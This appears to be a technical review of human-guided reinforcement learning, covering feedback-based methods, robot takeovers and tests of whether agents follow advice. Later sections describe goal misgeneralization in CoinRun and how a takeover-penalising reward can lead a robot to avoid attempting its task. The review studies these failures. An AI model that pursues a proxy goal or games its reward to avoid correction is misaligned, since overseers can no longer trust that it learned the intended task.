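People use a reward button to guide a learner as well as to give it feedback. In a kitchen game that Thomaz and Breazeal presented in 2006, players taught a simulated robot a task by sending it rewards and punishments. The robot was an ordinary reinforcement learner, so it treated each signal as feedback on its last action. Players also sent rewards in advance to steer what it did next. If the robot has just put down a spoon for no reason and a player sends a reward to draw it towards the bowl, the robot's estimate of the value of putting down spoons goes up.

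Thomaz and Breazeal then added a separate channel for guidance about the next action. With it, the robot failed less often and needed less training. The channel may have helped both by narrowing the robot's choices and by keeping signals about future actions out of the reward. Similarly, players who had a separate button for encouragement were less likely to use rewards to encourage the robot.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal found in *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* that players also adjusted their teaching as they formed an idea of how the robot learned. A player who decides that the robot ignores punishment may stop punishing it, whereas a simulated expert that is right 80% of the time stays that accurate whatever the agent does.

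A trainer's silence can carry information, because some trainers praise correct actions and don't react to wrong ones, while others do the reverse. Suppose an action is equally likely to be right or wrong before any feedback. If the trainer praises 80% of correct actions and punishes 20% of wrong ones, an action met with silence is 80% likely to be wrong. If the trainer has the opposite habits, it is 80% likely to be right. An algorithm that skips the moments without feedback loses this information, and one that assumes the wrong habits learns the opposite of what the trainer's silence meant.

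### Predicting the trainer instead of the reward

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) dropped the task's reward. Their agent learns to predict what feedback the trainer would give for each action, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't need to plan ahead because the trainer already considers later consequences when giving feedback, such as the gap a move in Tetris will leave several pieces later. By its third game, the agent cleared more than 50 lines per game on average, and Knox and Stone describe it as learning ten times faster than the best agents learning alone. The sessions were short. In the instructions for *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone tell Tetris trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of real training.

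TAMER's original model was a weighted sum of features, which is too simple for screen images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a neural network, the feedback-only method that DQN-TAMER later combined with a DQN. For each signal $h$, the network reduces the loss

$$\ell=w\,\big[\hat H(s,a)-h\big]^2$$

where $\hat H(s,a)$ is the predicted feedback and $w$ is the probability that the trainer meant this particular action. Warnell and colleagues assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds was equally likely. At 20 steps per second, one press of the button therefore labels 76 steps, each with a weight of about 0.013. Most of these labels are accidental, and the network has to find what the praised stretches of play have in common.

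The Deep TAMER experiments used the Atari game Bowling, where the player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. Each of nine trainers played two games, practised giving feedback for ten minutes and then trained a new agent for fifteen. On average, the agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes of training and a professional game tester after fifteen. Neither a double DQN nor the original TAMER, which nine people also trained, learned anything useful in that time.

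The agent never learned from the game's score, so its improvement must have come from the trainers' feedback. This is clearer evidence than methods that mix feedback with reward can provide. Six of the nine agents played better than the person who had trained them. But with only nine people, the 95% confidence interval for that proportion runs from about 30% to 93%, and each trainer's own score came from just two games.

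The assumed feedback delay affected the results. Trainers tended to wait until the pins had fallen, two to four seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues also tried a delay distribution from earlier TAMER work, with an average of 0.56 seconds, and got worse results with eight trainers. That distribution gives less than 1% of its weight to delays of two to four seconds, compared with 53% for the uniform distribution. With the shorter delays, the agent credited nearly all the feedback to the ball rolling down the lane, when it was too late to change the throw.

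Trainers had less influence on what information the network extracted from the screens. Before the trainers started, Warnell and colleagues trained the network's first half to compress two screens, or 51,200 pixel values, into 100 numbers from which another network could redraw the screens. They then froze that half, so feedback could change how the agent used the 100 numbers but not what they represented. If the compression had lost a detail the trainers were watching, their feedback could not have restored it.

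### Praise that depends on past behaviour

TAMER's prediction depends only on the situation and the action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people also judge an action by what the learner was doing before. Online workers were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After every step, the worker gave feedback on a slider, where −50 stood for a mild electric shock and 50 for praise and treats.

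The dog's behavior was programmed, not learned. In its first two episodes, it followed one of three programs. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog took a detour around them, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third episode every dog took the detour, so all the workers judged the same first step.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
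|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it followed bad behaviour and punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues don't state how many workers took part. They also told workers in advance whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so the ratings may reflect that description as well as the dog's behaviour.

They propose that feedback resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent would do on average:

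$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the return if it follows the policy from the start. Suppose the bad route is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 4 for a dog that has been taking the bad route and −4 for a dog that has been taking the best route. So a punishment of 4 shows only that this dog has been doing better, not that the detour is a bad route. An agent that stores both judgments as facts about the detour averages them to zero.

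The advantage doesn't exactly fit the results, either. A dog that always takes the detour does no better or worse than usual by taking it again, so its feedback should be zero. But the workers who rated this dog gave the lowest average rating of the three groups, although the difference from the "good" group wasn't statistically significant. They may have rated it low because they had already punished the detour twice and seen no change.

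### Learning from relative feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, uses the trainer's signal $f$ directly to change the agent's policy:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

In COACH, positive feedback makes an action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely, in proportion to the strength of the signal. Unlike DQN-TAMER, COACH does not store past praise, so old praise can't conflict with new feedback when a trainer's standards rise.

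The difference appeared in a test on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer first taught a version of TAMER to stay still in front of a ball, using many rewards in quick succession, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once, and it drove off. TAMER had added up the rapid rewards into a high predicted reward for staying, and the single reward lowered that prediction below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

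COACH learned five behaviours on the robot, each in under two minutes, including moving back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but tended to forget earlier lessons. However, the trainer was one of the paper's authors and deliberately used strategies that COACH was built for, such as giving less praise as the robot improved. The results show that COACH can work with an expert trainer on a real robot, but not how an untrained person would do with either algorithm.

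COACH provably converges to a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage on average. The robot version also uses an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that fades over time, to credit earlier actions with late feedback. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) extends the proof to an algorithm of this kind. When an agent follows its own policy, the advantages of its actions average to zero. Crediting an earlier action with later feedback therefore adds noise but doesn't systematically favour any action. A real trainer has to estimate the policy by watching the agent, so the feedback will match the true advantage only roughly.

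COACH also needs the right setting for the delay in human feedback, which has no standard value. MacGlashan and colleagues set it to 0.2 seconds on the TurtleBot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which combines COACH with deep networks, found that just over one second worked for its own task and trainers.

### Fifty trainers and a learned stand-in

Most studies of live feedback have had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers, as Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) point out in *GUIDE*. They recruited 50 adults with no prior knowledge of the tasks or the algorithm. Trainers watched the agent and moved a mouse over a scale from −1 to 1 instead of pressing buttons. The program read the mouse's position on the scale at every step and added the value to the task's reward. Based on trials with themselves, the researchers assumed that feedback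 lagged behind the agent's behavior by two seconds in a bowling game and one second in two maze games.

The agent played two maze games, searching for a treasure in one and chasing an opponent in the other. It learned with DDPG, an algorithm that works like Q-learning but can choose from a continuous range of actions. After a person had given feedback for ten minutes, a neural network trained on their signals replaced them as adviser for another ten.

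In the maze games, the guided agents reached a success rate up to 30% higher than plain DDPG and matched its performance in half the time. In bowling, which gives a reward after every roll, guidance made little difference. In the treasure game, guided agents uncovered the maze faster during the first ten minutes, but the unguided agents later caught up. This early difference is direct evidence that feedback changed exploration, which a success rate alone can't provide.

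GUIDE beat a continuous-action version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points, averaged over all 50 trainers. Continuous feedback can't explain the whole gap, because GUIDE also used the task's reward, while the Deep TAMER agent learned from feedback alone. Adding feedback to the task's reward is a form of reward shaping, but it isn't potential-based, so it can change which policy is optimal. In the treasure game, the agent gets −1 for each step and 10 for the treasure. If a pleased trainer leaves the mouse at 0.6, the penalty for a step shrinks to 0.4, and the agent has less reason to hurry. If the mouse stays at 1, the penalty disappears.

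Like TAMER, the learned stand-in predicts feedback from only the situation and the action, so it can't give less praise as the agent improves. COACH's dog experiment contradicts the assumption that feedback depends only on these. Zhang and colleagues show the stand-in's predictions for eight steps from two unseen runs. In seven of the eight, the prediction matched a hand-written reward on whether the step was good or bad. The sample is small, and agreement in sign is little evidence of how the network made its predictions. Zhang and colleagues call it an open question how the stand-in interprets the agent's behaviour.

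Before training, participants took six short tests of skills such as mental rotation, reaction speed and predicting a ball's movement. The 15 people with the highest scores produced better agents than the group as a whole. Scores on mental rotation and a similar test of fitting shapes together best predicted overall success, and people with better reaction scores did better at the chase.

The size of the overall relationship is unknown, because *GUIDE* prints a Pearson correlation of 7.522, which can't exceed 1. The correlations between individual tests and tasks are also uncertain. Each test had only six trials, and someone guessing at mental rotation would get two right on average. Six tests and three tasks give 18 possible correlations, of which about one would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. Still, the trainer's identity clearly affected the results, and a simulation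 with one type of adviser would have missed that.

### Frustration and obedience

Krening (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, directly measured whether people would want to train an agent again, which scores also don't show. Her agent treats a spoken instruction like a push. If someone says "right", it moves right at once, keeps going for a set number of steps and then returns to its own policy. It stores the instruction for every square it crosses on the way and follows it again on later visits, unless the person gives a new one. Everywhere else, it learns from reward.

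In the game Krening used, the agent has to find an injured person and bring them to an exit without walking into radiation. In a simulation where each instruction lasted five steps, "down" and "right" were enough to guide the agent along the shortest route, which took ten steps and earned a reward of 102 but passed next to the radiation. Four instructions sent it on a safer route that took twelve steps and earned 100. Krening regards being able to steer the agent this way as an advantage, because a person may care how the agent does a task as well as how much reward it gets.

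In another simulation, which made the same setting look bad, the adviser had a 20% chance of giving advice at each step. When an instruction carried the agent into a wall, the agent stored that instruction for that location and kept bumping into the wall, often for many episodes, until the adviser happened to correct it. A person would have stepped in quickly. Krening writes that she might have rejected a setting that works well with people if she had not noticed this. Simulated advisers can therefore make a method look worse than it is, as well as better.

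For the human study, she recruited 24 people who weren't machine learning experts, among them a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. Each trained her agent and a policy-shaping agent that learned from spoken praise and criticism, in random order, and stopped when satisfied or tired of it. Participants rated each agent from 0 to 10 on frustration, transparency (how clearly it used their input), speed of response, performance and intelligence.

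Participants rated Newtonian Action Advice significantly better on all five measures. They also trained that agent faster, and it earned more reward in fewer steps, although they gave both agents a similar amount of input. The same people trained both agents, which strengthens the comparison because a person's patience or irritability affects both sets of ratings.

The cause of the difference is less certain, because the agents also needed different speech software. The advice agent had to recognise four words, while the policy-shaping agent had to classify free remarks such as "You're wasting time" as positive or negative, using a program trained on film reviews. If the program misread some remarks, participants would have found the agent confusing even if policy shaping itself worked.

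Whether an agent follows advice probably matters to advisers as well. Krening found that an agent that follows advice only some of the time is more frustrating because it seems to disregard what people tell it. According to *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, earlier work by Krening and Feigh found that teachers' satisfaction was highly correlated with quick responses and adherence to advice. This is a problem for methods that protect an agent from bad advice. UPIES, for example, stops following an adviser whose advice leads to low returns, and a person who doesn't know the reason may think the agent is simply ignoring them.

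People's experience affects the guidance they give, since a frustrated trainer may give up, and one who can see what the agent is doing may teach differently. The feeling of being understood is a measure of that experience, but it doesn't verify what the agent learned. Someone who talks Krening's agent around the radiation may believe that it has learned to avoid radiation, and may rate it as transparent and intelligent. The agent has instead stored a direction for each square. If the radiation later moved onto the route, the agent would still follow those directions, because stored advice always overrides its own estimates.

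A questionnaire can't detect this because participants rate the agent before the radiation moves. For explanations given during training, Retzlaff and colleagues list fidelity (how accurately an explanation reflects the model) separately from users' survey answers.

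## Robots trained with human takeovers

Random exploration is least practical on a real robot. One attempt at plugging in a cable can take 20 seconds, so a robot makes at most 180 attempts an hour. The chain of 20 two-way choices needs about a million attempts on average, which would take 243 days at that rate. Someone also has to reset the scene after each attempt, and a careless push can damage the contact pins of a computer part.

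A takeover changes where the robot collects data. Suppose a robot is pressing a memory card against the edge of its slot. Left alone, it may collect a hundred more examples of pressing on the edge. If a person lifts the card and moves it over by two millimetres, the next examples come from just above the slot, where the robot has a chance of inserting it. The person's movement also enters the training data as an example of how to get out of a jam. Ordinary demonstrations rarely contain such examples because a skilled demonstrator seldom jams the card.

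### HIL-SERL step by step

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, developed HIL-SERL, the system that many later methods extend or use as a baseline. Training on a task goes as follows:

1. The operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. A classifier learns to tell them apart, and the robot gets a reward when the classifier detects success.
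2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches and can take over at any step with a 3D mouse. The robot's own steps go into a second buffer, and takeover steps go into both.
4. A separate process, the learner, draws half of each training batch from each buffer, updates the networks and periodically sends the robot the new policy.

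The two buffers give takeovers extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 5,000 steps and the other 50,000, the learner draws each takeover step 11 times as often as one of the robot's own steps. This ratio grows as the robot's practice fills the other buffer.

The learner is off-policy, so it can learn from the operator's actions without having to imitate them. It estimates how good each action was from what happened next, so the robot can learn to choose a better one. HG-DAgger, an older method with the same kind of takeovers, trains the robot to copy the operator's corrections, including clumsy ones.

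HIL-SERL does train its gripper with a DQN, but not its arm. The arm can move in infinitely many ways, so a network can't list every action and pick the best. Instead, a second network, the actor, learns to propose movements that the value network rates highly. A gripper has only three actions, "open", "close" and "stay", and two grippers have nine combinations. The gripper's target is

$$y=r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta);\theta^-\big)$$

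This is the double DQN form. A small penalty for gripper actions discourages the robot from opening and closing its gripper needlessly.

Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task themselves, because this makes the value estimates too high, especially early in training. In the data, the robot's mistake is then followed by the operator's success, so the network may learn to value the mistake as if it were harmless.

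### Results and the effect of takeovers

The table shows eight of the tasks. For the first six, the imitation results come from HG-DAgger, with as many episodes as reinforcement learning and a similar number of takeovers. For the last two, the robot copied 50 and 200 demonstrations, respectively.

| Task | Training (hours) | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
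| Installing a solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Handing an object from arm to arm | 2.5 | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |

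Each figure comes from 100 trials, and even 100 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task against 9.6 for imitation.

Some of this success came without takeovers. For the Jenga task, Luo and colleagues used 30 demonstrations and no takeovers, because correcting the robot in the middle of a whip stroke is impractical. They tested the effect of takeovers directly on three other tasks. Without any human data, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations, ten times the usual number, but no takeovers, it succeeded in 48% of trials with the memory card, 0% with the dashboard and 100% with the pan. So takeovers made a large difference on the two assembly tasks, but the robot could learn to flip the object in the pan without them.

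### Getting more out of each takeover

Takeovers can make a robot too certain too soon. If an operator keeps steering it to a cube in one place, it may settle on that movement and stop trying others. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *E2HiL*, filter out training steps that would cause such a collapse. They estimate how an update changes the policy's entropy $H$, the same measure of indecision that guided bandits can use to decide when to ask:

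$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a\mid s),\;\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is the advantage of the action, adjusted for an entropy bonus. If the actions that are already most likely also have the largest advantages, the update makes them even more likely and entropy falls. In each batch, the program leaves out the 5% of steps with the smallest estimated effect and the 10% with the largest.

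On one task, takeover steps had an average effect of 10.3, compared with 0.2 for the robot's own steps, and most of the discarded steps came from takeovers. E2HiL therefore improves learning partly by discarding some of the operator's steps.

Deng and colleagues report that E2HiL achieved 24.9% higher success and 9.3% fewer interventions than existing methods over ten tasks. These averages seem to mix different units. The reported gains in success are a relative 45% on four tasks, 17.5 percentage points on six others, and about 6.6% in two comparisons with a different baseline. Weighting these by the number of comparisons gives 24.9%, and the same calculation for interventions gives 9.3%. The results for the six tasks are easier to interpret. Success rose from 66.7% to 84.2%, while the share of steps under human control fell from 59.4% to 50.0%.

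Another problem is that operators take over at inconsistent times. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

The timing of takeovers matters in GAINS because a takeover counts as criticism. The robot gets 10 for success and loses 1 on the step just before a takeover, so if the timing is inconsistent, the same action is sometimes punished and sometimes not. GAINS therefore learns the distribution of possible returns instead of only their average, and rates each action by the lower part of that distribution. Suppose one action returns 10 half the time and −1 otherwise, while another always returns 4. The first has the higher average,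 4.5, but it averages only 2.1 over the worst 70% of outcomes, so the robot chooses the second.

GAINS exceeded a 90% success rate within 35 to 60 minutes on two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. Zhang and colleagues counted every episode with a takeover as a failure, so the operator's help could not inflate this figure.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, deal with operators whose actions are useful but not optimal. A penalty for departing from human actions, like the margin loss for DQNs, can keep a robot from improving on them. ReF-HIL instead learns a reference action and its value from successful human data, and penalises the robot's value network only if it rates that action too low. It also puts a fence around actions similar to those people chose:

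$$Q(s,a)=\begin{cases}B(s)+\Delta A(s,a) & \text{inside the fence}\\ B(s)-c-\lVert a-a_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2 & \text{outside}\end{cases}$$

$B(s)$ is the value of the reference action $a_{\text{ref}}$, $\Delta A$ is the learned advantage of another action over it, and $c$ is the penalty for one step. Suppose $B$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.01. An action inside the fence that seems better by 0.1 gets a value of 0.7, so the robot can adopt it. An action outside the fence at a distance of 0.3 gets a value of 0.5, no matter how high the network's untested estimate for it was.

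ReF-HIL succeeded in 91.7–100% of trials on five tasks, including unscrewing a cap and routing a cable with two branches. The fence didn't always help, since success at assembling gears rose from 95% to 100% without it.

HIL-SERL had the same 20 demonstrations in these tests but succeeded in 0–16.7% of trials. It reached 66.7% as the baseline on E2HiL's six tasks and 100% in its developers' own experiments. The tasks, robots and operators all differed, so the algorithm's success rate in one laboratory is a poor guide to its success rate in another.

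### Does human supervision scale?

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance*, argue that human supervision doesn't scale because each robot needs its own supervisor, supervisors get tired and less accurate during long sessions, and some are better at it than others. Chen and colleagues didn't measure fatigue. The timing data from GAINS support the claim that operators are inconsistent, but those data come from people watching videos, not from long training sessions.

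Their alternative, AGPS, replaces the operator with a large vision-language model. A faster program compares the robot's camera images with recorded demonstrations and calls the model when they differ too much. The model then either plans a corrective movement or draws a box in space that the robot may not leave, which is a form of action restriction. With AGPS, the robot learned to insert a USB plug in 8 minutes and to hang a decorative knot on a hook in 50 minutes. HIL-SERL was slower on both tasks and never succeeded with the knot in the first 42 minutes. Each success rate comes from only ten trials.

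The model failed at all ten USB insertions when working alone because it couldn't locate the socket precisely enough. It could still show the robot roughly where to search. AGPS used no human takeovers during training, but people still had to record demonstrations and reset the scene.

*UniIntervene* presents a less complete replacement, a program of the same name that takes over when the robot stops making progress. It computes a risk from the estimated progress $V$, where 1 means the task is finished:

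$$R_t=(1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\gamma_r^{\,i}\big[\epsilon-(V_{t-i}-V_{t-i-1})\big]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the progress expected per step, $K$ is the number of recent steps considered, and $\gamma_r$ gives older steps less weight. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and the robot's progress has been stuck at 0.3 for five steps, the risk is about $0.7\times0.1=0.07$ before discounting. If the risk is high enough, the program looks up a similar past failure, finds a promising state that followed it, and steers the robot towards a similar state.

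Across five tasks, adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. The success rate rose from 81% to 88%, but with 100 trials per method, this difference could be due to chance.

A person who steers 14.6% of the time could, in principle, look after several robots. If three robots need help independently of each other, at least two will need it at once about 6% of the time, compared with 27% at the original rate. With six robots, the figure is 21% even at the lower rate. Each robot may therefore not need its own operator, though an operator watching several must still notice which one needs help. Supervision also takes less labor than the argument implies if it ends after two hours of training and the finished policy can run on many robots.

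The argument for keeping a person as a backup is that a model can't handle some failures. *UniIntervene* acknowledges that people remain important for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures. Its recovery program relies on past interventions, so it is least reliable in situations they don't cover. Proofs about asking for help also rely on a mentor to prevent irreversible mistakes.

### What falling takeover rates show

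The intervention rate is usually the share of steps in which a person controls the robot, though AGPS instead counts how often the model intervenes. In HIL-SERL's training curves, the rate fell to zero as success rose to 100%. The robot may have learned the operator's corrections or learned to avoid the situations that prompted them, or the operator may have become more lenient.

In HIL-SERL, operators deliberately take over less as the robot improves, so a falling takeover rate does not show that the robot can do the task alone. Trials without an operator are essential for testing this. In a ReF-HIL experiment on cable routing, takeovers fell at a similar rate early on with and without an extra imitation penalty. After about 70 minutes, the robot trained without the penalty succeeded 90% of the time and the one trained with it 45%, though each version had just one training run. With UniIntervene,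 the human takeover rate falls partly because a program makes some of the corrections.

A reward that penalises takeovers can encourage a robot to avoid attempting its task. Suppose a robot under GAINS's rewards either inserts a plug for 10 points or triggers a takeover for −1, and the episode then ends. If its chance of success is below 1 in 11, it scores higher on average by staying still, as long as waiting carries no penalty and nobody intervenes. The real robots lose 0.05 points for each ordinary step, which makes waiting less attractive. Zhang and colleagues saw similar caution in simulation when they removed a part of GAINS that helps it learn from large rewards. The robot committed fewer safety violations but succeeded less often.

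Researchers can put a robot into the kind of situation that used to require a takeover to test whether it has learned to handle that situation or only to avoid it. Luo and colleagues forced open the grippers of robots trained with HIL-SERL in the middle of a task, and the robots picked the objects up again. But in a test by Chen and colleagues, a robot trained with HIL-SERL froze in a position to one side of the paths that operators had shown it. Even a successful recovery may not come from the operator's corrections, since Luo and colleagues attribute the regrasping to what the robots discovered while exploring on their own.

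## Tests of whether an agent followed its advice

An adviser tells an agent to avoid the left of two doors. In training, the left door is always red and pays nothing, while the right door is always blue and pays 1. The agent predicts the reward behind a door as

$$\hat r = 1 + w_1\,\text{left} + w_2\,\text{red}$$

where "left" and "red" are 1 if the door has that property and 0 if it doesn't. For the right door, the prediction is 1 whatever the weights. For the left door it is $1+w_1+w_2$, which is correct whenever $w_1+w_2=-1$. The weights $(-1,0)$ mean "avoid the left door" and $(0,-1)$ mean "avoid red doors". An agent with either pair takes the right door in every training episode, so the return is the same. A thousand more episodes would only repeat the same equation.

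The two rules disagree once someone paints the left door blue. The left rule still predicts 0 for that door, but the colour rule predicts 1. If the right door is now red, an agent following the colour rule goes through the left door.

The training method determines which weights the agent ends up with. Gradient descent from zero changes both weights equally, because the two inputs always match, and stops at $(-0.5,-0.5)$. Suppose the programmer codes red as 3 instead of 1. Each update then changes the colour weight three times as much as the other weight, and training stops at $(-0.1,-0.3)$. The agent now predicts 0.9 for a blue left door and 0.1 for a red right door, so it judges almost entirely by colour, even though the advice and the training return are the same as before.

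*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a general version. If two goals have the same best policies in every training situation but diverge elsewhere, training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one. The proof uses an agent that is good at the wrong goal everywhere. Training doesn't rule this agent out, because in training it is also optimal for the right goal. The proof doesn't show that this failure is common. Returns can be even less informative than in the door example, because under potential-based shaping fully trained agents earn the same return whatever the adviser said.

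Scoring behaviour instead of reward doesn't help distinguish which rule an agent follows if the situations stay the same. *RDA* (2026) measures an "alignment rate" by having the language model GPT-4.1 rate how well a trained agent's behaviour in videos matches the instruction. If the blue door is also the one on the right, a video of the agent taking it would deserve full marks whether the agent's rule was to choose the blue door or the right one.

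### Comparing the adviser's ranking with the agent's

Verma and colleagues, who posed the problem of verifying advice conformance, proposed comparing what the adviser prefers with what the agent's reward favours. Their adviser gives advice by choosing between images of a simulated humanoid robot. The comparison goes as follows:

1. A program samples states of the robot and pairs them.
2. The adviser picks the better state in each pair, and the winners meet in further rounds until one is left, as in a knockout tournament.
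3. The program condenses the results into a preference tree, in which each state appears once, above the states it beat.
4. The program repeats the tournament from the same starting pairs, but this time the agent's shaped reward picks the winners. This produces the agent's tree.

Suppose there are four postures, and the adviser prefers A to B, C to D, and then A to C. A is at the top of the tree, with B and C below it and D below C. If the agent's reward reverses only the choice between A and C, then C moves to the top, with D and A below it and B below A. A single disagreement can therefore move every posture to a different level. But the tournament covers only three of the six possible pairs. It never compares B with C, so the agent's reward could reverse the adviser's preference between them without changing the tree.

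The adviser's tree also supplies the guidance. A formula turns a state's place in the tree into an advice reward $F$, and states outside the tree get a value based on their similarity to those in it. The agent learns from $R(s)+z(s)F(s)$, where $R$ is the task's reward and $z$ is a weight on the advice. The agent also learns $z$, which lets it discount bad advice.

In the first experiment, the advice was identical to the task's reward $R$, the learned weight $z$ was roughly constant, and the two trees matched. Verma and colleagues take the match as a sign that the trees correctly identify an agent that uses its advice, but it is weak evidence of this. The agent's reward was $(1+z)R$, which ranks states in the same order for any constant $z$ above $-1$, so the trees would match even at $z=0$, where the agent ignores the advice completely.

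In the second, more informative experiment, the adviser preferred the robot to stand upright, while the task rewarded walking. The agent's tree showed that its shaped reward favoured bent postures over straight ones. The agent still came close to the best return, so an adviser who saw only the score might have concluded that the advice had worked.

Verma and colleagues then showed both trees to 20 people. All of them recognised that the trees expressed different preferences, and 17 (85%) said that the agent's tree favoured bent postures. The questions were easy, however. Participants were told that the adviser's tree favoured a straight posture and asked whether the agent's favoured a bent one, which suggests the answer. The researchers report no control with matching trees, so someone who always answered "different" would have passed the question about whether the preferences differed.

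The study used one environment and PPO, not a deep Q-network. A more serious limit is that the method builds the agent's tree from the shaped reward the agent trained on and never inspects the policy network. If the shaped reward penalised the red left door, a preference tree would show that penalty correctly, but the network could still have learned either rule.

### Removing and reversing the advice

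Large experiments with vision-language-action models have tested more directly whether agents follow advice, by changing the advice. These models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They mostly learn by copying demonstrations, so they provide only indirect evidence about guided reinforcement learning, but they are relevant because a network can use or ignore an instruction, as it can advice.

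An agent can ignore its instructions with little loss of performance. In *LangForce* (2026), a model that never received instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials over 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that did. When *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) substituted random letters for the instruction to put salad dressing in a basket, the robot made nearly the same movements. It also reached for the dressing after the experimenters had removed it from the scene.

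*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested when a policy depends on its instructions, using the model OpenVLA-OFT in 21,350 simulated episodes. In one set of tasks, the same scene allows ten different goals, so only the instruction identifies the right one. In another, the layout of the objects is enough to identify the task. When the instructions were unreadable, a policy trained on both sets succeeded in 10% of trials on the ambiguous scene, the rate expected from guessing, and in 100% of trials where the layout was enough. The same network therefore depended on its instructions in one setting but not in the other, a difference that a single conformance score for the whole agent would hide.

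*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also found that blank instructions hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT where the layout was enough to identify the task. However, it reports a significant drop only on long tasks, not on the ambiguous scene. Leaving the instruction blank may not have the same effect as making it unreadable.

A drop in success is hard to interpret, because nonsense may disrupt a network that never understood the instruction. Reversing the advice avoids this problem, since an agent that follows it then has to do something specific and different. *LA4VLA* (2026) gave models opposite instructions, such as "left" and "right". The robot moved in clearly different directions when each instruction came with its usual image, but not when the image was missing or mismatched. Because the difference depended on the images, a reversal test should change only the advice.

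A weak reaction to a changed instruction can be a good or a bad sign, depending on the change. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) found that two recent models reacted strongly to empty instructions and to changed directions, but only weakly to rephrasing and to the names of objects that weren't there. The weak reaction to rephrasing is desirable because the meaning stays the same, but the weak reaction to missing objects suggests that the models weren't checking the instruction against the scene.

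### Moving the coin

When features occurred together in training, the tester has to separate them, because changing the advice isn't enough. The standard experiment with neural agents uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a PPO agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

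The agent had no adviser, but the ambiguity is the same as with the doors, because "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same return. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still coped with the enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the experiment as its example of the problem.

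The rule "go to the wall" would also explain this behaviour. To distinguish it from "go right", Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. The agent did so all 114 times it got there, which supports "go right". But the estimates of future reward made by the agent's critic, another part of the network, peaked just before the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to these estimates across 950 images. The policy and the critic had thus learned different rules from the same rewards. A deep Q-network has no separate policy that could diverge from its value estimates, though the estimates themselves could still depend on the wall.

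When coins were placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent missed far fewer coins in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

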